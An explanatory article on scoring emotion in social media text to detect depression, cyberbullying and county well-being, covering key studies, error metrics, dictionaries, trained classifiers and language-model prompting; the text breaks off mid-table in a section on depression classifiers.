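# Detecting depression, cyberbullying and community health from emotion in written language: methods and limits

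## What emotion detection is used for and how its results are scored

Emotion detection in text is the automatic scoring of the emotion that a piece of writing expresses. A program takes in a post, a chat message or several years of tweets and returns numbers for how sad, angry or positive the wording is. These scores are mostly used as evidence for something else. Medical researchers hope to identify patients who may be depressed, schools buy software that scans pupils' messages for signs of bullying or violence, and public health researchers estimate how the residents of a county are doing. Anyone using a score therefore needs to know how the conclusion is inferred from the words and how often that inference is wrong.

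### A patient, a school chat and a county

For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients in the emergency department of a city hospital to share their medical records and Facebook history. The final sample was 683 people, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression on file. Using only posts from before the date of diagnosis, the researchers scored how often each person had used about 5,400 common words and two-word phrases and how often the posts touched on 200 topics. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new text or a person to a category, to estimate the probability that each patient's record would come to contain a depression diagnosis. Emotion was only one of the predictors, since patients who later received the diagnosis had used more sad words but had also used "I"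 and "my" more often and talked more about hospitals.

The study looked back at old posts, so nobody acted on those scores. Medical Xpress quotes Eichstaedt's hope that such a tool would raise "yellow flags" and one day steer people into treatment. A classifier raises a flag when a score passes a threshold, to indicate that someone should look at a person or conversation. Facebook was already acting on flags of its own. According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI*, its engineers trained a classifier on posts that users' friends and family had reported, and specially trained staff review what it finds. In urgent cases the company contacts local emergency responders; MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) gives a figure of 3,500 reports in the first year. In some high-risk situations, OpenAI notifies parents who have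 linked their account to their teenager's account on its chatbot ChatGPT, so the person who acts may be a parent.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her in a school chat about her tan and calling her "Mexican", which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, her school's monitoring software, picked up the message. Officers arrested her that morning, she spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software scored the message, adults concluded that she had made a threat, and the school, the police and a judge acted. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated it as a teachable moment.

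That alert concerned a threat, but the companies in this market offer to detect bullying too. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, reviewed the websites of 14 of them. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, six reported a second check by a human team, and two said that their own staff respond to crises and may contact the police at their discretion. Bullying is probably harder to detect in a single message than a threat. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, define cyberbullying as intentional and repeated online aggression with an imbalance of power between the parties, and a single message is seldom enough to tell whether any of those conditions holds. Some researchers therefore label and score the whole thread, called a session, as *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) documents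 for datasets from Instagram, Vine, Weibo and Twitter.

In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) estimated how satisfied with life the people of each county were. They scored more than a billion tweets with known locations, from 2009 to 2015, for positive and negative emotion, combined the scores by county, and checked the estimates against 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. This kind of work does not flag individuals. In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) produced weekly depression and anxiety scores for US counties, intended for public health researchers and policymakers, who have little survey data at a finer scale than the state and the year.

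### From words to a conclusion

Detecting depression, bullying or community health this way takes three inferences: from the words to the emotion they express, from that to the emotion the writer feels, and from the feeling to the condition, the act of bullying or the health of the community. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) divides the early part of this process into four separate targets: what the writer feels, what the writer is trying to convey, what a reader perceives, and how emotional the wording is, regardless of whose emotion it describes. Many systems measure only the last, whatever their makers set out to detect. Outsiders usually label the training examples, so the labels record what readers perceived.

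The words of a joke can suggest an emotion the writer isn't expressing. Facebook (2018) gives the example "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". A human reads this as exasperation, but the company's early model flagged so many harmless posts of this kind that it was no use to human reviewers.

The emotion a text expresses may not be the emotion of the person who posts it. Someone who posts a verse from a break-up song may not be sad, even though the lyrics are. Schools have had the same problem with older texts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites records of monitoring software flagging pupils for opening web pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*. One student in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

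People can also feel distress without writing it down. A depressed man who posts only cheerful holiday captions will score as cheerful. Eichstaedt and colleagues found 176 patients with a depression diagnosis and some Facebook history, but 49 of them had written nothing there before the diagnosis appeared in their records, so no classifier could have detected their depression from earlier posts. Monitoring may lead people to write even less about their distress. Eichstaedt and colleagues caution that people may change what they write if they think others will observe and use it.

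Even a score that captures what the writer feels may not support a conclusion about depression, cyberbullying or community health. A woman who writes sad posts for a month after her father's death need not have depression. Two friends who trade insults as equals use hostile words, but neither is bullying the other. Even in a real bullying thread, anger does not identify the bully. *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (2020) used posts from ASKfm, a question-and-answer site popular with adolescents, and about a third of the 5,380 posts labelled as part of cyberbullying came from victims or from bystanders defending them. Regional habits of word use can also mislead comparisons between places. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words that Jaidka and colleagues counted with LIWC, the best-known emotion dictionary (a list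 of words tied to emotions, whose occurrences a program counts). People reported lower well-being in counties where those words were used more.

Mohammad regards inferences about large groups as more dependable than inferences about one person, on whom a system often has little relevant information. More text, though, cancels only errors that fall randomly in both directions. One sarcastic post has little effect among a thousand sincere ones, but a region's frequent use of "lol" still skews the results after a billion tweets.

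A classifier arguably need not get every link right. The one that Eichstaedt and colleagues built learns which words go with a later diagnosis, without estimating what anybody feels. If its predictions are accurate enough, how it makes them may not matter. Whether they are accurate enough depends on how people count the errors.

### Counting the errors

Imagine that a clinic screens 100 people, 20 of whom are depressed, and that a classifier flags 25.

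| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of true cases among the people screened (here 20%). Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true cases (15 of 25, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the classifier flags (10 of 80, or 12.5%).

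Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same ten people, who were flagged but are well. They make up 40% of everyone flagged but 12.5% of everyone who is well. A vendor could correctly report a 12.5% false positive rate while 40% of the alerts parents receive are wrong. The gap between these figures widens as cases become rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all 100 people whom the classifier puts in the right category, is 85% here, but a program that flagged nobody would still score 80%. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the 70 people whom the classifier correctly did not flag. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

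How good an F1 score is depends on the share of people in the sample who are depressed. If 20 of 100 people are depressed, a program that flagged everyone would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.33, so 0.67 is a real improvement. If half are depressed, flagging everyone would give a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. When Eichstaedt and colleagues cut their sample to equal numbers of depressed and other patients, their F1 was 0.66. They compared it with similar figures from earlier Twitter studies, but on its own it is no better than the score from flagging everyone.

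The better evidence for their classifier is its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinic example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a case and a non-case. If we know only whether the classifier flagged each person, 1,050 pairs (15 × 70) are in the right order, 50 (5 × 10) are in the wrong order, and the other 500 are ties, which count half. The AUC is then (1,050 + 250) ÷ 1,600, or 0.81.

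Eichstaedt and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.69 with one depressed patient for every five others, and 0.68 with equal numbers. The base rate hardly mattered, as expected, because AUC compares one case with one non-case at a time. For the same reason, a clinic cannot work out from the AUC alone how many of the patients it flags will not be depressed.

Outside research, people rarely have enough information to fill in the whole table. Lurye reports that Gaggle sent schools in Lawrence more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Precision was therefore a little over a third. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody counted the pupils in trouble whom the software missed.

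Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts have checked for missed alerts but don't estimate how often parents receive false ones. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. The title's two in 450 would be a recall only if every prompt had warranted its own alert.

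All of these measures depend on knowing which column of the table each person belongs in. That is decided by a reference measure, such as a clinical interview, medical record, questionnaire or survey. Eichstaedt and colleagues used diagnostic codes in hospital records, and they point out that such a code might reflect no more than a patient's own mention of past depression. Records also miss people who are depressed, because doctors fail to diagnose many cases. If four of the ten "false" positives in the table really were depressed but undiagnosed, and everyone else's record was right, the same classifier's precision would be 76% instead of 60%.

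Many studies use an easily obtained proxy label, such as a person having posted "I was diagnosed with depression". *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) describes classifiers that did well on data labelled this way but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis.

Even when a classifier's scores agree well with a sound reference measure, it may be unclear what they measure. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the thing it is named after rather than something that accompanies it. Among the patients Eichstaedt and colleagues studied, a topic made up of words like "hospital", "pain" and "surgery" had a slightly stronger link to a later depression diagnosis than LIWC's list of sad words did. The researchers note that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. But a classifier that relied on hospital talk would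 partly be detecting ill health, and might do much worse among, say, healthy students.

A county's score can't be checked against an interview, so Mangalik and colleagues check it in three other ways. They test whether the score is reliable, meaning that it comes out the same when they recompute it from a different sample of users, whether it agrees with an accepted survey, and whether it correlates with the outcomes that theory predicts, such as poor physical health.

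### A short history

Psychologists began by counting words in what people wrote or said, as Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker (2004) did with college students and Zimmermann and colleagues (2017) did with patients. Edwards and Holtzman (2017) and Tackman and colleagues (2018) pooled results of this kind. Social media studies followed from about 2013, including *Activities on Facebook Reveal the Depressive State of Users* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2013), De Choudhury, Gamon, Counts and Horvitz (2013) on Twitter, and Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014). Schwartz and colleagues (2013) studied well-being, and Van Hee and colleagues (2018) and Sprugnoli and colleagues (2018) built datasets of cyberbullying. Later work used language models, programs that learn patterns of wording from very large bodies of text. *Head versus heart* compared one called BERT with LIWC's word counts. Kazemi and colleagues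 have since examined bullying threads written entirely by such models. Researchers use such threads because real conversations between minors are hard to collect.

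## Turning text into emotion scores

Researchers turn a post into an emotion score in three main ways. They count its emotion words, train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, or put the post to a large language model with a question. All three do well on plain statements. They tend to part on posts like the last four of these, all invented and each ten words long:

- **Friends:** "I am so happy and grateful for my friends today"
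- **Complaint:** "I am not happy with how any of this went"
- **Train:** "Great, my train is late again. Love that for me"
- **Gig:** "That gig last night was so sick, I am dead"
- **Plates:** "I laid two plates again tonight. It's been a month"

### Counting words from a dictionary

LIWC (short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) had 6,400 entries in the version that *You've Changed* (2025) describes. The entries are words, word stems and emoticons, sorted into categories. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists "happy", "excited" and "grateful" among its positive emotion words, and "bad", "hate", "hurt" and "tired" among the negative ones. The program looks up every word of a text and calculates, for each category:

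score = 100 × (words in the category) ÷ (all words in the text)

A toy dictionary might have "happy", "grateful", "great" and "love" on its positive list and "sick" and "dead" on its negative list. The friends post has two positive words in ten, so it scores 20 for positive emotion, and the sarcastic train post gets the same score. The complaint scores 10 for positive emotion because the formula doesn't account for "not". The gig post, from someone who had a wonderful evening, scores 20 for negative emotion, and the plates post scores zero on both lists.

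Some programs correct some of these errors. VADER, a dictionary for social media text, has five extra rules, one of which handles negation. Reversing the score for "happy" after "not" corrects the complaint's score, but it doesn't help with the train post, which has no grammatical sign of sarcasm.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from Canada's National Research Council, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. Mohammad and a colleague built it by recruiting large numbers of people online to judge the words. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, Mohammad (2020) explains that they asked how English speakers perceive a word rather than what it made the judge feel, because judges agreed more on the first question. The lexicon therefore records associations, such as "party" with joy, even when a word doesn't name an emotion. As a result, a count of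 joy words will be high in a thread about a political party. Mohammad advises users to check the most frequent words in their texts and delete the lexicon entries that don't fit.

Other lists give each word a rating instead of a category. The Hedonometer, the instrument with which *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) traces the mood of novels, uses a list called labMT, for which people rated about 10,000 common words for happiness from 1 to 9. A text's score is the average rating of its words, with each word counted as often as it occurs:

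score = Σ (occurrences of word × rating of word) ÷ Σ (occurrences of word)

If the only rated words in a text are "happy" twice, with a rating of 8, and "tired" once, with a rating of 3, the score is (2 × 8 + 1 × 3) ÷ 3, or 6.3. (Those ratings are illustrative.)

Dictionaries have one real advantage, which is that anyone can see which words produced a score.

### Training a classifier on labelled comments

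A classifier can learn that "happy" and "not happy" express different emotions if its training examples include enough of both. To build *GoEmotions*, one of the most widely used sets of such examples, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) drew 58,009 short English comments from Reddit, after removing the most offensive ones and some of those expressing the most common emotions. Three raters read each comment and ticked any of 27 emotions that they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, or "neutral" if they were not certain of any. If no two raters ticked the same emotion, two more read the comment. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they did not see who wrote each comment or which forum it came from.

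The researchers kept only labels that at least two raters had chosen. They used 80% of the comments for training, 10% for adjusting the set-up and 10% for the final test. They added an output layer to the language model BERT, with one unit for each label. For every training comment, the model calculates a probability for each label, compares these with the raters' choices, and adjusts its internal weights slightly to reduce the error. Four passes through the data were about right, because with more, the model fit the training comments better but new comments worse. The trained model calculates 28 probabilities for a new comment, and any label with a probability above a cut-off counts as detected.

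The average F1 over all the labels was 0.46. It was 0.86 for gratitude, which people usually express by writing "thanks", and zero for grief, which was very rare in the data. Sadness had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.38, so raters had not marked sadness in 62% of the comments that the classifier labeled sad.

### How far the raters agreed

Some of that error comes from the labels. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

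kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 comments as sad, with 4 comments in common. They agree on 88 comments, the 4 that both marked and the 84 that neither did. Two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Although the raters agree on 88% of comments, the second marked only four of the ten that the first marked as sad.

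That is roughly how things stood for sadness in GoEmotions, where Demszky and colleagues calculated kappa from two randomly chosen ratings of each comment:

| Emotion | Raters' kappa | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Nervousness | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The emotions most relevant to detecting depression or anxiety rank near the bottom. Demszky and colleagues found few words that signal grief or nervousness, and suggest that readers may need more context to recognise these emotions. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites a study in which more labels fitted the GoEmotions comments when the context was missing.

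Papers disagree about the quality of these labels. Lecourt, Croitoru and Todorov (2025), in *Only ChatGPT gets me*, call the accuracy high because at least two raters agreed on an emotion for 94% of the comments. *Emo Pillars* calls the agreement rather low. The 94% figure is generous because it requires only two of three or five raters to share a label. Three or more did so for just 31% of the comments. Demszky and colleagues also defend the labels with a statistical analysis in which raters distinguished all 27 emotions far more reliably than chance, which is good evidence that the categories aren't arbitrary. But with 58,000 comments, even quite weak agreement will be statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that any single label is trustworthy.

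Low agreement between raters affects both training and testing. A classifier that perfectly recognised what each comment expressed would still be marked wrong wherever the raters had made a mistake. The usual remedy is to drop comments on which no two raters agree, but this makes the test easier than real use. Demszky and colleagues dropped 7% of comments before training and testing, and these were probably the ambiguous ones.

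Unreliable scores also make real relationships look weaker than they are. In the standard theory of measurement, the correlation researchers observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of each measure's reliability. If sadness in posts truly correlates at 0.40 with a depression questionnaire, and the sadness score has a reliability of 0.36, researchers would find a correlation of only 0.40 × √0.36, or 0.24, even with a perfectly reliable questionnaire.

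Disagreement between annotators isn't always error, though. Mohammad, whose ethics sheet sets out 50 considerations for anyone building or using emotion recognition, questions the assumption that each text has one right label. Several may be appropriate, and a majority vote keeps only the perceptions of the majority group. But keeping every label lets in careless and malicious ones, so Mohammad suggests looking for statistical methods that keep several suitable labels while discarding noise.

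### Asking a large language model

With a large language model, a researcher can write an instruction instead of supplying labelled examples. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) sent models one Reddit post at a time. The instruction listed eight emotions linked to depression, including sadness, emptiness, hopelessness and suicide intent, and required "true" or "false" for each in a machine-readable format. It contained no worked examples, an approach called zero-shot prompting.

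The best model tested, Gemma 3, had an F1 of 0.75 with all the emotions pooled, compared with 0.80 for a classifier trained on posts from the same collection. Results varied widely between models. One small model found 33% of the emotions that human labellers had marked, with a precision of 0.83, and another found 90%, with a precision of 0.56. A user can't tell from the instruction which of these results to expect.

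Gulino and Petrucci then turned the answers into a severity score. Suicide intent adds three points, hopelessness and worthlessness two each, and the other five emotions one each. A total of seven or more counts as "severe depression". Their example of a model's output reaches seven without suicide intent. The cut-offs imitate those of clinical questionnaires, but none of the people who wrote the texts filled one in, so "severe depression" here means only a high weighted count of emotion labels.

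Here are the five invented posts again. The dictionary column is exact for the toy word lists above. The other two columns are illustrative guesses at typical answers, not the output of any real system.

| Post | Toy dictionary | Trained classifier (illustrative) | Language model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 20 positive | Gratitude, joy | Gratitude, joy |
| Complaint | 10 positive | Disappointment | Disappointment |
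| Train | 20 positive | Love | Annoyance |
| Gig | 20 negative | Sadness | Excitement |
| Plates | 0 on both | Neutral | Sadness |

The classifier gets the train post wrong, plausibly because of the word "love", which was by far the strongest sign of the label "love" in Demszky and colleagues' data, as "great" was of admiration. A large language model is more likely to have had "love that for me" in its training data as a joke. Its answer on the plates post is also the one most people would give, but it depends on details that the post doesn't include. The writer may have lost a husband, or she may have a flatmate who moved out a month ago and find her own absent-mindedness funny.

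### Language models against trained classifiers

In early 2025, a trained classifier still looked like the safer choice. Lecourt and colleagues tested eleven language models on GoEmotions with all 28 labels. The best, GPT-4o, had an average F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.52 for a BERT classifier trained on the dataset.

Part of that gap may come from the wording of the prompt. Their basic prompt, modelled on an earlier study's, asked which emotion the text arouses in most readers, whereas the raters had judged what the writer expressed. The two can differ, since many people will feel pity on reading a frightened comment. Rewording the prompt raised the score of an older model, GPT-3.5, from 0.23 to 0.29, but the better prompts also included the number of emotions the raters had chosen, which nobody would know for a new post.

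*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares how well systems classify text as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten social media datasets in five languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with no training examples, had an average F1 of 0.706, and a classifier trained separately on each dataset had 0.717. Two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text, did as well as GPT-6 Luna. Across four versions of the question, the best systems' F1 scores typically varied by about 0.01, much less than the prompt effects found in 2025.

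The averages are close, but the results vary widely between datasets. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.85 on German Reddit posts against the trained classifier's 0.71, but 0.56 on GoEmotions against the classifier's 0.78. GoEmotions had nearly 25,000 training comments and no other dataset had more than 4,300, so training set size may explain the difference, though Piccolo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the datasets differ in other ways.

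A trained classifier probably also learns the habits of the people who labelled its examples. When Piccolo and colleagues tested their classifier on datasets other than the one it was trained on, the average F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.553. The best training data for a test set was often the same collection in another language, which suggests that how people gathered and labelled the texts mattered more than the language. A current language model is therefore usually the better choice for someone without labelled posts of their own. Language models scored 8 to 15 points higher than classifiers trained on other datasets.

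These tests are easier than real use because Piccolo and colleagues removed every text that had more than one of the four emotions and every GoEmotions comment labeled neutral. Real posts are often neutral, and the tests don't measure how often a system finds sadness in neutral text. The number of labels also matters. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports over 88% on every measure for a trained classifier with six emotions, while the best classifier in *Emo Pillars* reaches an F1 of 0.55 on the 28 labels of GoEmotions.

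### The writer's report or a reader's impression

All the scores in the previous section measure agreement with labels, so it matters who supplied the labels. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier emotion datasets, 13 of which were labelled by people other than the writers. The exception, ISEAR, came from a survey that asked people to describe times they had felt each of seven emotions.

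In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' own emotion labels with labels from other people and from language models. The 123 writers, all social media users in the United States, submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year and labelled them with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

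Neither readers nor language models closely matched the writers' labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The average F1 was 0.28 for readers whose background differed from the writer's, 0.32 for readers who shared it and 0.40 for the models. The models and the readers with a shared background had the same precision, 0.38, so the models' lead over them came from recall. On sadness and grief, readers who shared the writer's background did as well as the models or better.

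The study by Li and colleagues is fairly strong evidence that a reader's impression is a poor guide to the writer's own account. It doesn't quite show what the writers felt, because the researchers asked them which emotions their posts expressed, up to a year after they had written them.

Shu and colleagues tested language models against emotions that writers reported themselves. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which the writers named their own emotion, in phrases like "I feel" or "I am", hid the emotion word, and asked 14 models to supply it. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. The models seldom found the exact word, though some got the broad emotion right. Exact matching is a harsh test, because it counts "scared" as wrong when the writer put "afraid", which means nearly the same thing. The test also covers only people who say outright how they feel, whose emotions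 are presumably the easiest to identify.

Mohammad argues in an ethics sheet that no one should claim that a system can determine a person's emotional state from their writing. Illnesses such as depression change how people express emotion, and some autistic people express it differently from most of the people whose texts a system was trained on. Mohammad concludes that systems that can't handle such differences shouldn't be used where their decisions could harm people. That would rule out quite a few current uses of flags but still allow tools that help patients record their moods for a clinician.

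### Categories or dimensions

Researchers have to decide what to score before labelling starts. Most datasets use categories such as joy, anger and fear, and many take them from the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose theory holds that a few basic emotions are universal. The ethics sheet notes that much of this theory is now in doubt, but that researchers can score these categories without accepting it, since people do talk about their feelings in these terms.

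The main alternative is to score each text on a few continuous scales, usually valence (from negative to positive), arousal (from sluggish to active) and dominance (from feeling controlled to feeling in control). Broad distinctions like valence are easier to get right. When Demszky and colleagues merged their 28 labels into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, the classifier's F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. With only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, it was 0.69. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that 36,308 GoEmotions comments, as represented inside seven open language models, grouped more clearly by positive and negative than by specific emotion. A simple classifier trained on the representations could still recover the specific emotions.

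Valence alone does not distinguish anger from sadness, so a school looking for bullying and a clinic looking for depression would get the same low score for very different posts. Arousal separates the two emotions to some extent, because angry people are typically more agitated than sad ones.

### One post or an average

The dictionary was wrong about four of the five invented posts, but researchers still use dictionaries. They are cheap, and *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) says that they are good enough for averages, though less accurate than trained models on single sentences. The usual evidence is a 2023 study by Teodorescu and Mohammad, which compared dictionary scores over time with the true curve. According to *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), the match was 0.9 or better when each point on the curve averaged at least 100 posts.

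If the error on each post is random, with a typical size of 20 points, the error of an average over n posts is about 20 ÷ √n, or 2 points for 100 posts and 0.2 for 10,000.

A consistent error stays in the average, as the error from "lol" did in the county scores. If a fifth of someone's posts are sarcastic like the train post, and each scores 20 points too high for positive emotion, her average will be 4 points too high whether she has written a hundred posts or a million. The error cancels out when she is compared with herself a year earlier, provided she was just as sarcastic then, but not when she is compared with a neighbour who is never sarcastic.

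Mohammad therefore recommends comparing dictionary scores between years or between people, because a count on its own means little. He also recommends reporting that the use of anger words grew by 20%, not that anger grew by 20%. He warns against drawing any conclusion about a single sentence from the emotion associations of its words. In the example above, the typical error is still 9 points with five posts, and a school that has to decide about one chat message has no other messages to average it with.

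## Building a depression classifier: labels, features and results

One sad post is weak evidence that its writer is depressed. Researchers therefore collect many posts from each person, determine separately who is depressed, and train a classifier to distinguish those people from the others. The results probably depend at least as much on how researchers decide who counts as depressed, and whom they choose for comparison, as on the software.

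### Where the labels come from

The most trusted label is a clinician's diagnosis after an interview. The clinician asks about each symptom of depression in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and judges whether the symptoms have lasted long enough and done enough harm to count as an illness. Samples are small because a professional must interview every participant. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) pooled the results of 15 classifiers, and the eight that used clinicians' diagnoses had only 77 to 366 participants each.

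Questionnaires are a cheaper source of labels. The PHQ-9 has one question for each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and people rate how often they had each symptom over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Many studies count a total of 10 or more, out of 27, as depression. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, which *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes as a critical sign of severity. The total includes symptoms whatever their cause, so a recent widower can reach the cut-off without having a depressive illness.

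Researchers can use medical records to label thousands of people at once, because hospitals enter a standard code for each diagnosis. But the records miss undiagnosed cases and may date an illness long after it began.

People's own posts are the easiest source of labels. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, searched tweets for phrases like "I was diagnosed with depression", read about half of the roughly 5,000 matches to remove jokes and quotations, and kept 441 users. They argue that few people would falsely claim a diagnosis that carries a stigma, which seems right. A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that people who announce a diagnosis in public may differ from those who keep it private.

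Some researchers label all members of a depression forum as depressed, but people also join such forums because someone else is depressed. Gulino and Petrucci used their index of depressive emotions to score 469,692 Reddit posts from four forums. Posts on a forum for partners of depressed people scored lower than those on the main depression forum and higher than those on an anxiety forum. A classifier that relied on the emotion in those posts would label some of these partners as depressed.

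### Choosing patients, controls and dates

Eichstaedt and colleagues took their labels from medical records. Over 26 months, researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department, and 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media. Of these, 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook. The hospital system's records listed depression for 176 of them, of whom 114 had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the diagnosis first appeared. The study's depressed group is therefore about 1% of the patients approached, and includes only people who were willing to take part and wrote a fair amount.

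A classifier also needs people without the condition, called controls. For each depressed patient, the researchers randomly picked five others who had no recorded depression and had written at least 500 words before the same date. One control had too few words once emojis were removed, which left 683 patients and controls. Because a patient and her controls share the same date, the classifier can't tell them apart by what everyone was posting about that year. The five-to-one ratio roughly matches how common depression is.

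The controls were also healthier than a random sample would have been, because the researchers excluded 40 people who had only related diagnoses, such as recurrent depression, bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 36 who took antidepressants without having a depression code. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a clinic would have to classify such people too, and they are probably the hardest cases. The published accuracy is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than a clinic would get.

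Leaving out posts written after the diagnosis kept the classifier from learning to recognise talk of therapy and medication, which would not help detect depression early. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman instead used up to 3,200 of each user's most recent tweets, regardless of when the diagnosis was made.

### Training and testing

The frequencies of words, phrases and topics gave each patient about 5,600 numbers. Eichstaedt and colleagues combined them with logistic regression, which calculates the probability of a depression diagnosis as

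p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is one of the patient's numbers and each b is a weight that the program learns. A positive weight on "hospital" raises the probability for people who use the word often. With 5,600 weights and 683 patients, the program could find weights that fit every patient by coincidence and would be useless for anyone else. The researchers therefore added a penalty that grows with the square of each weight, which keeps weights small unless the data strongly support a larger one.

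To test the classifier on patients outside its training data, the researchers divided the patients into ten groups, trained it on nine and scored the tenth, and repeated this until every patient had a score. Each depressed patient stayed in the same group as her five controls. All the patients came from one emergency department, so this does not test how well the classifier would work elsewhere.

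| Predictors | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words, phrases and topics | 0.69 |
| The 200 topics alone | 0.65 |
| Length and frequency of posts | 0.59 |
| Age, sex and race | 0.57 |
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.54 |

Adding the other predictors to the words did not raise the score above 0.69. The words evidently carried information that a patient's age, sex and race did not. The score was still just below 0.70, the usual threshold for good discrimination.

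The researchers then tested how early signs of depression appear. For 307 patients who had written something in each of seven six-month periods, they trained the classifier on one period at a time. The AUC was 0.72 for the six months just before the diagnosis and 0.62 for a period that ended three months before it. Only 56 of these patients had depression, so both figures are imprecise. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives ranges of about 0.64 to 0.80 and 0.54 to 0.70. The study is decent evidence of a weak signal three months before diagnosis. It can't show that six months of posts work better than a patient's whole history, because the whole-history AUC of 0.69 is well within the range for 0.72.

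### The comparison with questionnaires

Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their classifier does about as well as screening questionnaires, but they did not give their patients a questionnaire. They relied on a 2011 study of 1,551 elderly Americans by Noyes and colleagues, which compared two depression screening questionnaires with the diagnosis codes in claims to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Eichstaedt and colleagues used the study's published tables to calculate each questionnaire's recall and false positive rate, treating the diagnosis codes as correct. The results lay close to the classifier's curve.

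The comparison is loose because the Facebook patients were 30 years old on average, and depression may appear differently in old age and go unrecorded for different reasons. The codes also came from insurance claims in one study and hospital records in the other.

Diagnostic codes are a poor test of a questionnaire's accuracy. If 20 of 100 people are depressed but doctors have recorded it for only ten of them, a perfect questionnaire would flag all 20, and ten of those flags would count as false positives when checked against the codes. The comparison supports only the conclusion that Facebook posts agree with hospital codes about as well as questionnaires agree with insurance codes. To find out which detects depression better, a study would need to have the same people share their posts, fill in a questionnaire and see a clinician.

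### What emotion adds, and what the hospital adds

To see which kinds of language went with a later diagnosis, Eichstaedt and colleagues tested each topic and each LIWC word list separately, adjusting for age, sex and race. These are some of the standardised coefficients, for which 0 means no relationship:

| Kind of language | Typical words | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
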